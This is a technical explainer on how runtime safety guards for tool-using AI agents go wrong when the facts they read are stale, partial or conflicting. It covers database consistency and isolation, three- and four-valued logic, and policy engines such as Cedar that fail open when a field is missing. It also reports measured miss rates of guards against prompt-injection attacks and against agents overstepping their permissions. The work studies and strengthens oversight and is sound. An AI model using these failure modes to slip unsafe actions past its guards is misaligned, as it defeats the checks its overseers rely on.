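# Stale and partial state in runtime safety checks for tool-using AI agents

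## What a guard checks, and how its picture of the world goes wrong

A runtime safety check for an AI agent is software that tests an action just before it happens. Many checks depend on facts stored elsewhere, such as whether a shop has already refunded an order, and can give the wrong result when that information is old or incomplete.

A tool-using agent is a language model connected to tools, which are functions that do things like send an email, change a booking or pay out money. The model itself produces only text. To use a tool, it writes a tool call, which is text in an agreed format that names the tool and the values to run it with. For example, a call to refund a customer might name a refund tool and give an order number and an amount of 80 GBP. Other software runs the tool and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next step. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes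 this arrangement as a contract between the application and the model, in which the cycle repeats until the model stops making tool calls.

A guard is software outside the model that decides whether a proposed tool call may run. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for checking at the tool call. Everything an agent does to the outside world passes through one, and a tool call, unlike the model's reasoning, has a fixed structure that ordinary code can test. A person can also do the checking, and the specification of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, recommends that a human always be able to deny a call. In practice, people stop paying attention, so software increasingly does the checking. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts,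 and that of 1,053 paid testers who were each shown one clearly dangerous command partway through a session, 13.6% caught it.

### Conditions on the request and conditions on the world

Some of a guard's rules depend only on the request. *Understanding Cedar policies*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, gives an example for a refund tool in which the user must be John and the amount must be under $500. The amount comes with the call, and the name comes from John's login token. AWS applies such rules at a gateway that intercepts traffic between agents and tools (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026), and it limits the context a rule can use to the tool's input parameters (*Schema constraints*). The gateway does not look up the order. A rule like this can still be wrong, but the mistake is in its text. In AWS's example, the stated requirement is "$500 or less"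 but the code admits only amounts below 500, so the gateway would always refuse a refund of exactly $500.

"Nobody has refunded this order yet" is a safety condition, meaning a statement about the world that must be true for the guard to allow the action. Nothing in the call shows whether it is true, so the guard has to read another system. It needs the authoritative state, which is the current value in the system that owns the fact, not a copy held elsewhere. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) similarly distinguishes stateless policies, which use only what arrives with the request, from stateful ones, which also read facts that other actions keep changing, such as order status, stock, an approval, or a budget shared by several agents. Only stateful policies can give wrong results because state is old or missing.

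Some checks that seem to concern only the request also depend on data stored elsewhere. "Amount at most 100" concerns only the request if the number 100 is written into the rule. If the 100 comes from a table of limits that a manager can edit, the guard must read the table, and the table can change. Login tokens raise the same problem. A token that carries the user's role shows the role on record when the identity system issued it, and the user may have changed jobs since.

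### One refund and its five facts

Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts*, use an example small enough to carry through the whole subject. A customer-service agent proposes to refund 80 GBP, under a limit of 100. Five things must hold:

- the order was delivered;
- the item is defective;
- nobody has refunded the order yet;
- 80 GBP is within the agent's current refund limit;
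- the agent has authority to issue refunds.

Suppose each fact is stored in a different system: the carrier's tracking service, the support desk, the payment provider, a table of limits and a permission service. The guard has to combine five reads to get an answer, and those reads can go wrong in several ways.

A stale read returns a value that the owning system has since changed. Suppose a colleague refunded the customer a minute ago, and the guard checks a copy of the payment records that lags by two minutes. The guard reads "not refunded", which was true until the refund and looks like any current value.

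A partial read lacks some of the facts the safety condition depends on. For example, the permission service may time out, leaving the guard with four of the five facts it needs. A worse case is a search that covers card refunds but not store credit. It returns an empty list, which is easy to mistake for proof that no refund exists.

Conflicting reads are answers from two or more systems that cannot all be true at the same moment. For example, the shop's order database shows no refund, but the payment provider lists one for 80 GBP. One of the records may be stale or contain an error. A guard can at least detect the conflict if it queries both systems, whereas one that queried only the order database would have let the agent go ahead.

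Now suppose that all five reads are complete, current and correct, and the guard allows the refund. Three seconds later, another worker refunds the same order by hand. Two seconds after that, the agent's refund reaches the payment provider, and the customer has received 160 GBP in total. Whether the agent's refund is safe depends on the state of the world at the commit, the moment when an action's effect becomes durable, which here came five seconds after the check. This interval is called the check-use gap, and the resulting failure is called time-of-check to time-of-use, or TOCTOU. Peng and Wu, writing about permissions, call it stale authorization, meaning that the system acts on a decision after the state that justified it has changed. Fresher reads shorten the gap but don't prevent the failure, and a wait for human approval can stretch the gap to hours.

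Many systems provide a version token, a number or tag that changes whenever a record changes. A guard that read version 11 of an order and now finds version 12 can detect that the order has changed, but not whether the change matters. Lyu and colleagues follow this refund through five later changes, from a new display name for the customer to a duplicate refund, and only some of them are reasons to stop.

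### Two ways to be wrong

A guard can allow an unsafe action (a false allow) or block a safe one (a false block). Bad state produces both errors. When the guard checks the lagging copy of the payment records, it misses the first payout and allows a second. When it uses a cached limit of 50 that a manager has since raised to 100, it blocks a valid claim for an amount over 50.

Neither the false-allow rate nor the false-block rate means much alone, since a guard that blocks every call never makes a false allow. Experimenters therefore measure both, and lowering one tends to raise the other. The guard in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a second language model that works in two stages. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the quick first stage blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and let through 6.6% of dangerous ones that an agent had really attempted. Adding a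 slower second stage, which re-examined whatever the first had flagged, cut false blocks to 0.4% but raised false allows to 17%. The 17% comes from only 52 cases, about nine of which the guard missed.

A guard's false blocks can outweigh its benefits. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) compares an airline booking agent with and without ToolGuard, an earlier guard made of generated Python checks. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent, ToolGuard raised the number of forbidden requests refused in all four trials from 23 of 24 to 24. But the number of tasks calling for a legitimate change that the agent completed in all four trials fell from 13 of 26 to 5.

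*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested its guard against prompt injection, in which an attacker supplies text that steers the agent. The guard cut the success rate of attacks through direct instructions from 57.9% to 5.9%, but success on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. The drop in legitimate success is mostly due to the strict test setup, which gave no permission to write anything, so the guard was bound to block any legitimate task that needed a write. In the telecom tasks, which rarely need one, legitimate success stayed at about 75%, and the success rate of direct attacks still fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

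Stale state had little to do with these results. LeanGuard read the benchmark's live database, and Anthropic traced most of the Claude Code misses it examined to a misreading of what the user had consented to. These experiments show how well guards judge when they have the facts, but not how often bad information causes deployed guards to make mistakes.

### What existing guards can read

For stale and partial state, what a guard can read matters more than how it reaches a verdict. It may be able to read the request, the transcript of the session so far, or the live systems that hold the authoritative records.

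Rule engines apply explicit rules by a fixed procedure. Cedar, the language of AWS's refund rule, grew out of ordinary access control, and *Cedar* (2024) presents it as a way to move permission logic out of an application's code and into separate policies. Progent, built by Shi and colleagues, checks tool names and arguments against similar rules, but a language model drafts the rules from the user's task and revises them as results arrive. Any revision that widens what the agent may do needs approval. In the researchers' example, the agent looks up the user's handle on the chat service Slack and finds "alice", and the policy then allows messages only to "alice". This restriction is sensible, but the rule now contains a copy of a fact, and if the user's handle later changed, the rule would name the wrong person.

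*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) builds each rule from a trigger, a check and an enforcement step. For example, before a bank transfer, a rule can check whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, ask the user. The rule's author or a language model writes the check as a small function, and that code determines whether the check uses a live register or a list typed in last year. *Improving Correctness in Agentic AI with Execution Guardrails* (American Express, 2026) describes a guard for multi-step procedures that compares each call with the current workflow state and the completed steps, and rejects a transfer that arrives before its approval.

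Other guards check the agent with generated code. In *GuardAgent* (Xiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a language model reads the safety rules and the agent's input and output logs, then writes and runs a program that checks the logs against the rules. Its accuracy was above 98% on a hospital-records benchmark and above 83% on a web-browsing one. The web rules include "only members may shop", and each test case came with a user profile that stated whether the user was a member. The program only had to read the profile correctly, so the benchmark did not test what happens when a membership has lapsed but the profile still lists it.

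Model-based judges put the question directly to a language model instead of using a program. Kang and colleagues' PolicyGuard gives its judge the full conversation, because many company rules depend on what the customer said. When they removed the dialogue from a version of it, the judge approved no legitimate changes in any of 104 runs. *TACT-Bench* (2026) describes a rule-based guard that reads the current database but no dialogue, and so cannot distinguish a request to issue the approved outcome from a refund request by someone who intends to keep the item. However, the conversation is a poor source for the current state of the world because it contains the results of earlier lookups. An order status from the third turn may be well out of date by the twelfth. Judges are also slow. *NOMOS* (2026) found that a reimplementation of PolicyGuard increased running time by 74%.

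OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also has a judge, a separate agent that rules on actions outside a restricted working area by weighing the user's intent and the environment (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). It approved 99.1% of requests for such actions in real internal use and denied 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped.

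| Guard | Request | Transcript | Live system |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCore Policy, from AWS | inputs and login token | no | no |
| Progent, from Shi and colleagues | tool name and arguments | only through the model's rule revisions | no |
| AgentSpec, from Wang and colleagues | yes | yes | depends on how the author wrote the check |
| GuardAgent, from Xiang and colleagues | yes | input and output logs | no |
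| PolicyGuard, from Kang and colleagues | yes | full conversation | no |
| Claude Code auto mode, from Anthropic | yes | user messages and tool calls, without results | a few facts, since 2026 |
| LeanGuard, from Sankar and colleagues | yes | its own journal of events | a snapshot for each call |

Anthropic deliberately withholds tool results from the judge that checks Claude Code's actions, because hostile text can enter through them. It accepts that the judge then cannot distinguish a job identifier the agent found in a query from one it made up. By August 2026, Anthropic had begun to restore selected live facts. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, the judge now receives the current status of the code repository, and before a push it is told whether the destination is public. Anthropic attributes a fall in the judge's miss rate, from 12% to 7% on attacks devised by the safety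 testing firm Apollo Research, mainly to this kind of added context. The judge's verdicts now depend on those facts being current.

Most designs assume that the state a guard sees matches the real system. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), which trains a guard on the request, the policy and the visible state before the action, assumes an attacker who cannot alter that state. LeanGuard does the most to read the system's actual state. Before each decision, it takes a snapshot of the authoritative system, stamps it with a revision that serves as a version token, and denies the call if a required field is missing. Sankar and colleagues also proved the decision procedure correct in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The proof guarantees that an allowed call satisfies the policy on the facts in the snapshot, but they list as an assumption that the snapshot matches the system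 it came from.

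## What a database read guarantees

LeanGuard's proof assumes that a guard's facts match the system they came from. Whether they do depends largely on the database that answers the query. Databases differ in what they guarantee about a read, and even with the strongest guarantee, a guard can still reach a wrong verdict.

### Why a read can be old

Busy systems keep several copies of their data. In PostgreSQL, an open-source database, one server (the primary) accepts all writes and sends a log of them to other servers, called standbys or replicas. The standbys apply the log and answer read-only queries. Because the log takes time to arrive, the same query can return different results on the primary and a standby at nearly the same time, according to the PostgreSQL manual.

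Caches and search indexes are copies too. A cache might keep an answer for ten minutes to spare the database repeated requests, and during that time it returns the same answer even if the record has changed. Many shops also copy their records into a separate search index in the background, so a new refund may be in the database but missing from a search for the customer's refunds.

Even a read from the primary can be out of date. A PostgreSQL query reads from a snapshot of the data as it stood when the query began, while other programs go on writing. If a guard adds up a month of refunds with a query that runs for 20 seconds, the total is 20 seconds old when it arrives. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes another case, in which a write commits just before its confirmation times out, so the agent carries on from the state before the write.

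### How recent a read has to be

A system that keeps several copies of its data needs a consistency model, which is a rule for which values a read may return. The wrong verdicts below all come from a guard that checks whether anyone has refunded an order.

| Consistency model | What a read may return | A wrong verdict it still permits |
|---|---|---|
| Eventual consistency | any earlier value; the copies agree only some time after writes stop | The guard allows a second refund an hour after the first, because its replica has fallen far behind. |
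| Bounded staleness | a value no older than a stated limit, say five seconds | The guard allows a second refund three seconds after the first. |
| Read-your-writes | a value that includes at least the reader's own earlier writes | The guard catches a refund made in its own session but misses a colleague's. |
| Monotonic reads | a value no older than any the reader has already had | The guard rereads the order five times and gets the same old "not refunded" each time. |
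| Linearizability | the current value at some instant between the request and the answer | The guard correctly reads "not refunded", and a colleague refunds the order before the agent does. |

Under linearizability, a database with many copies behaves as if it had only one. Each read or write takes effect at a single instant between the request and the answer. That instant has already passed when the guard receives the answer, so no consistency model can close the gap between check and use.

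Read-your-writes and monotonic reads are guarantees within one client's session. If a guard and its agent connect separately, as they often do, the guard's reads may miss what the agent wrote a second ago.

PostgreSQL 19, released on 19 November, added direct support for read-your-writes on standbys (PostgreSQL, 2026). PostgreSQL's *WAIT FOR* describes the new command. After a write on the primary, the application notes the current log position number. Before it reads from a standby, it runs WAIT FOR with that number, and the command returns once the standby has applied the log up to that point.

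A guard that uses this wait can still read stale data in three ways. The application must take the log position after the commit, as Imseih (2026) points out in *Clarify WAIT FOR read-your-writes documentation*. If it takes the position between the update and the commit, the standby can return the old row even after the wait succeeds. An optional setting turns a timeout from an error into a status message, and a guard that ignores the message will read stale data. The command also compares positions only as numbers. When a standby takes over as primary, it starts a new branch of the log, and a position from the old branch can then count as reached even though the write it stood for is missing.

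The guard has no log position for a refund issued by a colleague. It can instead get the primary's current position and wait for the standby to reach it. This takes an extra request, but the read then includes everyone's commits up to the time of that request.

### Isolation between transactions

A guard must often read a database several times to reach one verdict, and other programs may write to it between those reads. Databases handle this with transactions, which are groups of reads and writes that take effect as a whole or not at all. A transaction's isolation level determines how much other transactions can interfere while it runs.

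The names of isolation levels don't reliably indicate what they guarantee. The SQL standard defined its levels by which of three kinds of error each had to prevent. *A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels* (Berenson, Bernstein and colleagues, 1995) described snapshot isolation, which prevents all three but can still produce results that running the transactions one at a time, in any order, could not. According to *Serializable Snapshot Isolation in PostgreSQL* (Ports and Grittner, 2012), PostgreSQL provided snapshot isolation under the name "serializable" before version 9.1, and Oracle's database still did so in 2012.

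Under read committed, PostgreSQL's default isolation level, each query reads only data committed before that query began, so two queries in one transaction can return data from different moments, as PostgreSQL's *Transaction Isolation* explains. Berenson and colleagues give an example with two accounts that hold 50 each. One transaction reads the first account and gets 50. Another then moves 40 from the first account to the second and commits. The first transaction now reads the second account, gets 90, and computes a total of 140, although the accounts together never held more than 100. This error is called read skew, and a guard that read the balances this way would allow a payment of 120.

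Snapshot isolation prevents read skew because the whole transaction reads from one snapshot. If two overlapping transactions change the same row, only one can commit. PostgreSQL's Repeatable Read level provides snapshot isolation. Snapshot isolation still permits write skew, in which two transactions check the same data against a rule and then change different parts of that data. Each check passes, but the combined result breaks the rule.

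Serializability requires committed transactions to have the same effect as running them one at a time in some order. If a transaction containing a check and its write is correct when run alone, it is also correct when run alongside other such transactions. But this serial order need not match the real-time order. A read-only check can return yesterday's state because it can be placed in the serial order before every transaction committed since then. A guard can therefore read that a purchase has not been refunded long after the refund. Ports and Grittner planned to offer such serializable but possibly stale reads on standby servers.

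Strict serializability also requires the order of transactions to respect real time, so a transaction that finished before another began must come first. It still permits a wrong verdict when the check and the action are separate transactions. If a colleague refunds a customer's order between the two, the sequence of check, first refund and second refund is still valid and respects real time. Preventing this requires either putting the check and the write in one transaction or using a conditional write that tests the same condition.

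### Write skew and how PostgreSQL catches it

Suppose two agents are clearing out storage. Two backups exist, A and B, and each has a row in a table. At least one backup must remain. Each agent's guard counts the rows in the same transaction that deletes a row, and the database uses snapshot isolation.

1. Agent 1's transaction starts. Its guard counts two backups and allows the deletion of A.
2. Agent 2's transaction starts before agent 1 has committed. Its snapshot also contains two backups, and its guard allows the deletion of B.
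3. Agent 1 deletes A's row.
4. Agent 2 deletes B's row.
5. Both transactions commit, and no backup is left.

If the agents had gone one after the other, the second guard would have counted one backup and refused. The ban on changing the same row doesn't help, because the agents changed different rows. Ports and Grittner illustrate the same pattern with the only two doctors on call, who each go off duty after a check shows that two are available.

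New rows can cause the same problem. In an example from Berenson and colleagues, a set of tasks cannot total more than eight hours. Two transactions each read a total of seven hours and add a one-hour task, bringing the total to nine. Neither changes a row that the other read, so comparing the version tokens of those rows would not reveal the conflict.

One fix, which Ports and Grittner mention, is to make the risky transactions conflict on purpose by requiring each of them to update the same dummy row. If both agents had to update a row called "backups" before deleting anything, snapshot isolation would let only one of them commit. But someone has to foresee the conflict and make sure every program updates the row. The Wisconsin court system, where Grittner worked, had hundreds of tables and more than 20 full-time programmers writing new queries, and found it infeasible to keep an analysis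 of possible conflicts up to date.

PostgreSQL's Serializable level finds these conflicts automatically, by a method called serializable snapshot isolation (SSI). Transactions run on snapshots as before, but the database also records what each one read. Suppose one transaction reads a row and an overlapping transaction changes it. The reader used the old version, so in any one-at-a-time order the reader must come before the writer. The backups produce two such constraints:

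- Agent 1 read B's row, which agent 2 deleted, so agent 1 must come before agent 2.
- Agent 2 read A's row, which agent 1 deleted, so agent 2 must come before agent 1.

No order satisfies both. A result can be reproduced by running the transactions one at a time if and only if the constraints don't form a circle. Searching for circles takes a lot of bookkeeping, so SSI uses a shortcut based on a theorem by Fekete and colleagues (2005). Every circle that snapshot isolation allows contains two read-then-overwritten constraints in a row, T1 → T2 → T3, and T3 is the first transaction in the circle to commit. T1 and T3 can be the same transaction, as with the backups. The database therefore only has to look for a transaction with one such constraint coming in and another going out.

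To find the constraints, PostgreSQL marks everything a serializable transaction reads with an SIREAD lock, which doesn't block other transactions. When another transaction writes to a marked row, the database records a constraint. The locks remain after the reader commits, until every overlapping transaction has finished, because a conflicting write may come after that commit. They also cover the gaps between index entries, so inserting a row that an earlier search would have found creates a constraint too. This is how SSI detects the conflict between the two one-hour tasks.

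If agent 1 commits first, PostgreSQL aborts agent 2's transaction with a serialization error. When it can, PostgreSQL aborts the transaction in the middle of the chain, because its retry starts after T3's commit and can't hit the same conflict. The retry must repeat the check as well as the write, so that agent 2's guard counts one backup and blocks the write.

Some aborts are unnecessary, because two consecutive constraints aren't always part of a cycle. After such an abort, a guard has to retry, but it need not falsely block the action. Ports and Grittner measured a serialization failure rate well below 1% in their main benchmarks, and a slowdown of less than 7% compared with snapshot isolation.

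The agent must also delay any action with effects outside the database until the transaction commits. According to PostgreSQL's documentation, an application should not treat data read in a serializable transaction as valid until that transaction has committed, except in certain read-only transactions. If agent 2 had deleted the backup file from storage during the transaction, the abort would have restored the row but not the file.

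SSI works only if every transaction involved uses it. In May 2026, Kyle Kingsbury, who runs the database-testing project Jepsen, reported in *Possible G2-item at SERIALIZABLE* what looked like a failure of PostgreSQL's Serializable level, appearing about once every 20 seconds under test. The test itself had caused the errors by running single statements outside any explicit transaction, so they used the default level, read committed. The same problem could affect the backups if an administrator deleted one by hand in an ordinary session.

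The discussion also turned up real gaps. The PostgreSQL developer Andrey Borodin (2026) reported that a common command, which inserts a row unless one already exists, can read the existing row without leaving a marker. A second gap involves savepoints, which let a program undo part of a transaction. If the serialization error occurs after a savepoint, the program can undo that part and commit the rest, although the whole transaction should have failed. Borodin wrote in August 2026 that it was hard to get committers' attention for SSI fixes. In November, Borodin's patch for the savepoint gap had the status "Ready for Committer".

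### Checks that only read

Many guards write nothing, but Fekete and colleagues discovered that such a check can still take part in an anomaly. Ports and Grittner give an example in which a business numbers its receipts by daily batch.

1. A transaction that will record a receipt reads the current batch number, 7.
2. Another transaction closes batch 7, sets the number to 8 and commits.
3. A report reads the number 8, concludes that batch 7 is closed and adds up its receipts.
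4. The first transaction files its receipt under batch 7 and commits.

Under snapshot isolation, a transaction that records a receipt, one that closes the batch, and a report that totals the closed batch can all commit even though the total omits the receipt. Without the report, there would be no anomaly, because the other two transactions are consistent with recording the receipt and then closing the batch. A guard that allows a payout only if it equals the total of a closed batch can read the same incomplete total as the report, and it would then allow the wrong amount.

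SSI catches this on the primary and aborts the late receipt, but it doesn't catch it on a standby because the primary has no record of what the standby's queries read. PostgreSQL does not offer serializable transactions on standbys, and its documentation warns that a query there can return a transient state that could not result from running the transactions one at a time in any order.

A guard that reads from the primary can ask for a deferrable read-only transaction, the one kind whose reads it can use before the commit. The database takes a snapshot, waits for overlapping writers to finish, and takes a new snapshot if the first proves unsafe. Ports and Grittner found that under heavy load this usually took one to six seconds and never more than 20. The snapshot is consistent, but it dates from before the wait, so it can be several seconds old. For a fact such as "not refunded", the consistency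 may not be worth the staleness.

A standby can also show changes in a different order from the primary. Jepsen's *Amazon RDS for PostgreSQL 17.4* (2025) found signs of this in healthy clusters of Amazon's hosted PostgreSQL, versions 13.15 to 17.4. In one case it reports, one transaction's reads included a change to row 89 but not one to row 90, while another's included the change to row 90 but not the one to row 89. AWS replied that ordinary PostgreSQL does the same at every isolation level when some queries go to the primary and others to a replica.

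Two guards can therefore return different results for the same refund. Suppose a manager cuts the refund limit from 100 to 50 GBP at almost the same time that the support desk confirms the defect. A guard on one server may read the confirmed defect and the old limit, and allow the 80 GBP refund. A guard on the other server may read the new limit but no confirmed defect, and block it.

### No common moment across systems

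All these guarantees apply only within a single database, and the refund's five facts are stored in five systems. Even if every system is linearizable and the guard reads each one correctly, the combined facts can describe a state that never existed.

Suppose a customer has received an 80 GBP refund as store credit. The guard checks for card refunds and correctly finds none. A colleague then converts the credit to a card refund, which adds the refund and cancels the credit. The guard checks for store credit and correctly finds none. It therefore treats the order as unrefunded, although a refund existed throughout the check. Rereading both systems would catch this conversion, but another change could occur between the second pair of reads.

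*When AI Agents Commit* (He and Yu, 2026) illustrates the same limit with a purchasing agent that reads stock levels, a supplier's certificate, a spending policy and a manager's approval. The database can put its own reads and writes into a valid order, but it cannot detect that the issuer withdrew the certificate while the agent was working out the purchase.

*Distributed Snapshots* (Chandy and Lamport, 1985) gives the classic method for recording a consistent state across several systems. The method assumes that the channels between systems deliver messages in order. One system records its state and then sends a marker on each outgoing channel before sending any other message. Each other system does the same when it receives its first marker. It then records the messages that arrive on each of its other incoming channels before that channel's marker. These messages were in transit, like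 a refund that has left the store-credit system but not yet reached the card system.

The combined record may not match the systems' state at any actual moment, but it is always a state they could have passed through between their state when recording began and their state when it ended. The store-credit mistake could not happen, because the record would show the refund in one system, in the other, or in transit between them. However, the method requires every system to take part, and a parcel carrier's tracking service cannot accept a shop's markers.

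### Facts that stay true

Chandy and Lamport wanted such records mainly to detect stable properties. A property is stable if, once it holds in one state, it also holds in every state the system can reach from there. Their standard example is deadlock, in which programs wait for one another in a circle and none can continue.

The age of a read matters much less for a stable condition, because if the condition held in an old snapshot, it still holds now. A guard also doesn't need to read stable facts at the same moment. If it reads three of them at different times and finds each one true, all three are true at the time of the last read. He and Yu use a similar idea in their design, which requires every fact an agent relied on to be protected until the commit, unless the fact cannot change before then.

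The rule applies only to a "yes". An old "no" to a stable question is weak evidence, because the answer may have since changed to "yes". For example, a lagging copy may show an order as undelivered when the parcel arrived this morning, and a guard that relies on the copy would then wrongly block the agent's action.

| Fact in the refund | Can it stop being true? | Is an old "yes" enough to allow? |
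|---|---|---|
| The order was delivered. | No, a delivery is a past event. | Yes |
| The item is defective. | Yes, if someone repairs it. "The item arrived defective" cannot stop being true. | Only with the second wording |
| Nobody has refunded the order yet. | Yes, at any moment. | No |
| 80 GBP is within the agent's current limit. | Yes, when a manager lowers the limit. | No |
| The agent has authority to issue refunds. | Yes, when someone revokes it. | No |

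The opposite of the third fact, "someone has refunded this order", is stable, meaning that once it becomes true, it stays true. A guard can therefore block a refund because an old record shows one, but it cannot allow a refund because an old record shows none. The limit and the authority can change in both directions, so an old read of either is not enough to block or allow a refund.

Whether a statement read from a database can become false depends largely on its wording. "The customer has the parcel" stops being true if the customer sends it back, but "the carrier delivered the parcel on 3 March" stays true. He and Yu make the same distinction for their supplier's certificate. The contents of the file never change, so a guard can check them at any time, but the certificate could stop being the one in force overnight.

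A record can also change when the fact it describes has not. If a driver scans the wrong parcel, the tracking service shows a delivery that never took place, and the carrier may correct the entry an hour later. A guard that reuses its earlier read because deliveries are permanent will miss the correction.

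## Judging a condition when facts are missing or in conflict

A guard has to reach a verdict from its reads, but often one read is missing or two disagree. True-or-false logic can't represent a missing or disputed fact. A program that uses it has to treat a missing fact as either true or false, often without anyone having chosen which, and that can determine whether a customer gets paid twice.

### A third truth value

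The logician Stephen Kleene described a logic with three values: true, false and unknown. "Unknown" means that the statement is true or false but the evidence doesn't settle which. "Not" turns true into false and false into true, and leaves unknown as it is. "And" and "or" work as follows, in either order:

| First statement | Second statement | First and second | First or second |
|---|---|---|---|
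| true | true | true | true |
| true | false | false | true |
| true | unknown | unknown | true |
| false | false | false | false |
| false | unknown | false | unknown |
| unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |

A condition that joins facts with "and" can be judged false while a fact is missing, but it can't be judged true. The refund of 80 GBP, for example, requires five facts to be true. Suppose the permission service times out, so the agent's authority is unknown. If the other four facts are true, the whole condition is unknown because it still depends on the agent's authority. If the payment provider lists an earlier refund, the whole condition is false, and the guard can block the refund without waiting for the permission service.

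A condition that joins facts with "or" is met if any one of them is true, even if the others are unknown. Suppose the shop accepts either the agent's role or a manager's sign-off as authority. If the sign-off is on file and valid, the agent has authority even though the guard could not read the role.

Kleene's tables sometimes give "unknown" when the known facts determine the answer. Suppose the shop refunds defective items up to 100 GBP and other items up to 90 GBP as goodwill, and the guard doesn't know whether this item is defective. For an 80 GBP refund, each rule evaluates to unknown, so "one rule or the other" does too, even though the refund is within the limit in both cases. This happens because the tables treat "defective" and "not defective" as unrelated unknowns, although exactly one of them must be true.

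A guard can find such cases by trying every possible value of the missing facts and checking whether the verdict changes. That takes two trials for one yes-or-no fact and eight for three. The tables are quicker and err on the safe side. They may give "unknown" for a condition that is settled, but they never give "true" for one that is still open.

### How SQL treats unknown

A guard must either allow or block an action, so an unknown condition has to lead to one of the two. SQL, the standard language for querying databases, has rules that handle unknown conditions in opposite ways. SQL marks a missing value as null, and comparing null with any value gives unknown. A WHERE clause selects only the rows for which its condition is true, so it leaves out those for which the condition is unknown. A CHECK constraint, a rule the database applies to every row written to a table, rejects a row only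 if its condition is false, so it accepts a row when the result is unknown.

Suppose a constraint requires a refund to be no more than the limit stored in the same row. If the limit is null, the comparison is unknown, and the database accepts a refund of 5,000 GBP. The table's designer can prevent this by also requiring the limit column to have a value.

Whether it is safe for a WHERE clause to drop unknown rows depends on whether a matching row blocks the action or allows it. Suppose a failed import has left the status of one refund empty. A guard that blocks a new refund if it finds one with the status "paid" will miss that row and allow another refund. A guard that allows a refund only if it finds an order whose refund total is zero will block if the total is null, because it finds no eligible order. The first guard fails open, meaning that it allows the action when it cannot establish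 the safety condition, and the second fails closed, meaning that it blocks.

Null also marks only missing values within a row. If the import lost the whole row, a search for refunds returns an ordinary empty result, with no null to show that data is missing.

### Prohibitions that a policy engine skips

Policy engines usually deny a request unless some rule permits it, so a missing permission leads to a denial. But if a prohibition fails to apply because its input is missing, another rule can still permit the request.

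Cedar, the language AWS's refund rule is written in, has permit and forbid policies, and a forbid policy that applies overrides every permit. The paper *Cedar* compares forbid policies to guardrails that rule out an action for everyone. But according to Cedar's security guide, the engine ignores any policy that causes an error, such as by reading a missing field. Suppose one policy permits refunds and another forbids them when the field "already refunded" is true. If the order service times out and the application leaves the field out, the engine skips the forbid policy and allows the refund.

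Cedar is deliberately designed so that it can allow a request even when a missing field prevents it from evaluating a policy that forbids some requests. The source code of its core library, version 4.11.0, includes a test in which one policy permits everything, another forbids everything when a certain field equals 2, and the request has no such field. The correct result in the test is "allow". A comment in the code records that the developers debated other ways of handling errors.

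Cedar's validator, which compares policies with a declared data format, flags any policy that reads an optional field without first checking that it is present. Adding that check prevents the error, but the policy may still fail to block an unsafe action. For example, "forbid if the field is present and shows a refund" passes validation but doesn't apply when the field is missing. The safe wording is "forbid unless the field is present and shows no refund". The developer's blog One Cloud Please gives a policy in this form, and suggests that an application could also override an "allow" that came with evaluation errors.

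Cedar has an optional feature that lets the application mark a value as unknown. The engine can then return the part of the policy that still depends on that value and finish the evaluation when the value arrives. In the library's tests, supplying "true" later gives "deny" and supplying "false" gives "allow". However, the ordinary yes-or-no call still returns "allow" when a permit policy applies and the only forbid policy depends on an unknown value.

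An older policy standard from the industry body OASIS, *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017), has a separate result called Indeterminate for a policy that the engine cannot evaluate. A draft successor, OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), extends the same model to formats other than XML. A missing attribute produces Indeterminate only if the lookup carries the setting MustBePresent, according to OASIS's *New Issue#83*, a correction posted to the standard's mailing list. Without that setting, the lookup returns an empty collection, so a prohibition that tests whether "refunded" is in the collection gets "false" and doesn't apply.

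Even with MustBePresent, the outcome depends on the rule for combining policies and on how the program that enforces the decision treats Indeterminate. An Indeterminate prohibition and a valid permission give Indeterminate under "deny-overrides" but Permit under "permit-unless-deny". When the result is Indeterminate, the standard allows the enforcing program to either deny or permit the request.

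Open Policy Agent, a widely used open-source policy engine, treats a missing field as "undefined", and a rule that depends on an undefined expression doesn't apply. But in its language, Rego, "not" turns undefined into true, so a rule that allows a refund if the order is "not refunded" also allows it when the field is missing. To block the refund in that case, the rule has to require that the field equal false.

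The table compares the engines in a case where a general permission applies and the input to a prohibition is missing.

| Engine and setting | What happens to the prohibition | Result | A way to make it block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | The engine skips it after an error. | allow | Forbid unless the field is present and safe. |
| XACML with MustBePresent and deny-overrides | It becomes Indeterminate. | Indeterminate | Have the enforcing program deny anything but Permit. |
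| XACML without MustBePresent | Its test on an empty collection is usually false. | Permit | Set MustBePresent. |
| Open Policy Agent, "allow if not forbidden" | It is undefined and doesn't fire. | allow | Require the field to equal the safe value. |

### When systems disagree

Kleene's "unknown" covers the case where a system gave no answer. It fits two contradictory answers less well, because the guard then has too much information. In 1977, the logician Nuel Belnap proposed four values for a computer that takes reports from several sources. Each value records whether any source has reported the statement as true and whether any has reported it as false.

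| Value | Some source reports it true | Some source reports it false |
|---|---|---|
| true | yes | no |
| false | no | yes |
| neither | no | no |
| both | yes | yes |

When the guard combines two statements with "and", the result has a report in favour only if both statements have one, and a report against if either has one. Combining "true" with "both" therefore gives "both", and combining "true" with "neither" gives "neither". Less obviously, combining "both" with "neither" gives "false", because the "neither" statement has no report in favour and the "both" statement has a report against.

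A cautious guard allows an action only on "true", so the fourth value never changes whether the action runs, only what to do next. When the value is "neither", the next step is to retry the read or try a different source. Retrying may not help with "both", because the same two systems may only return the same two answers, so the next step there is to find out which record is wrong.

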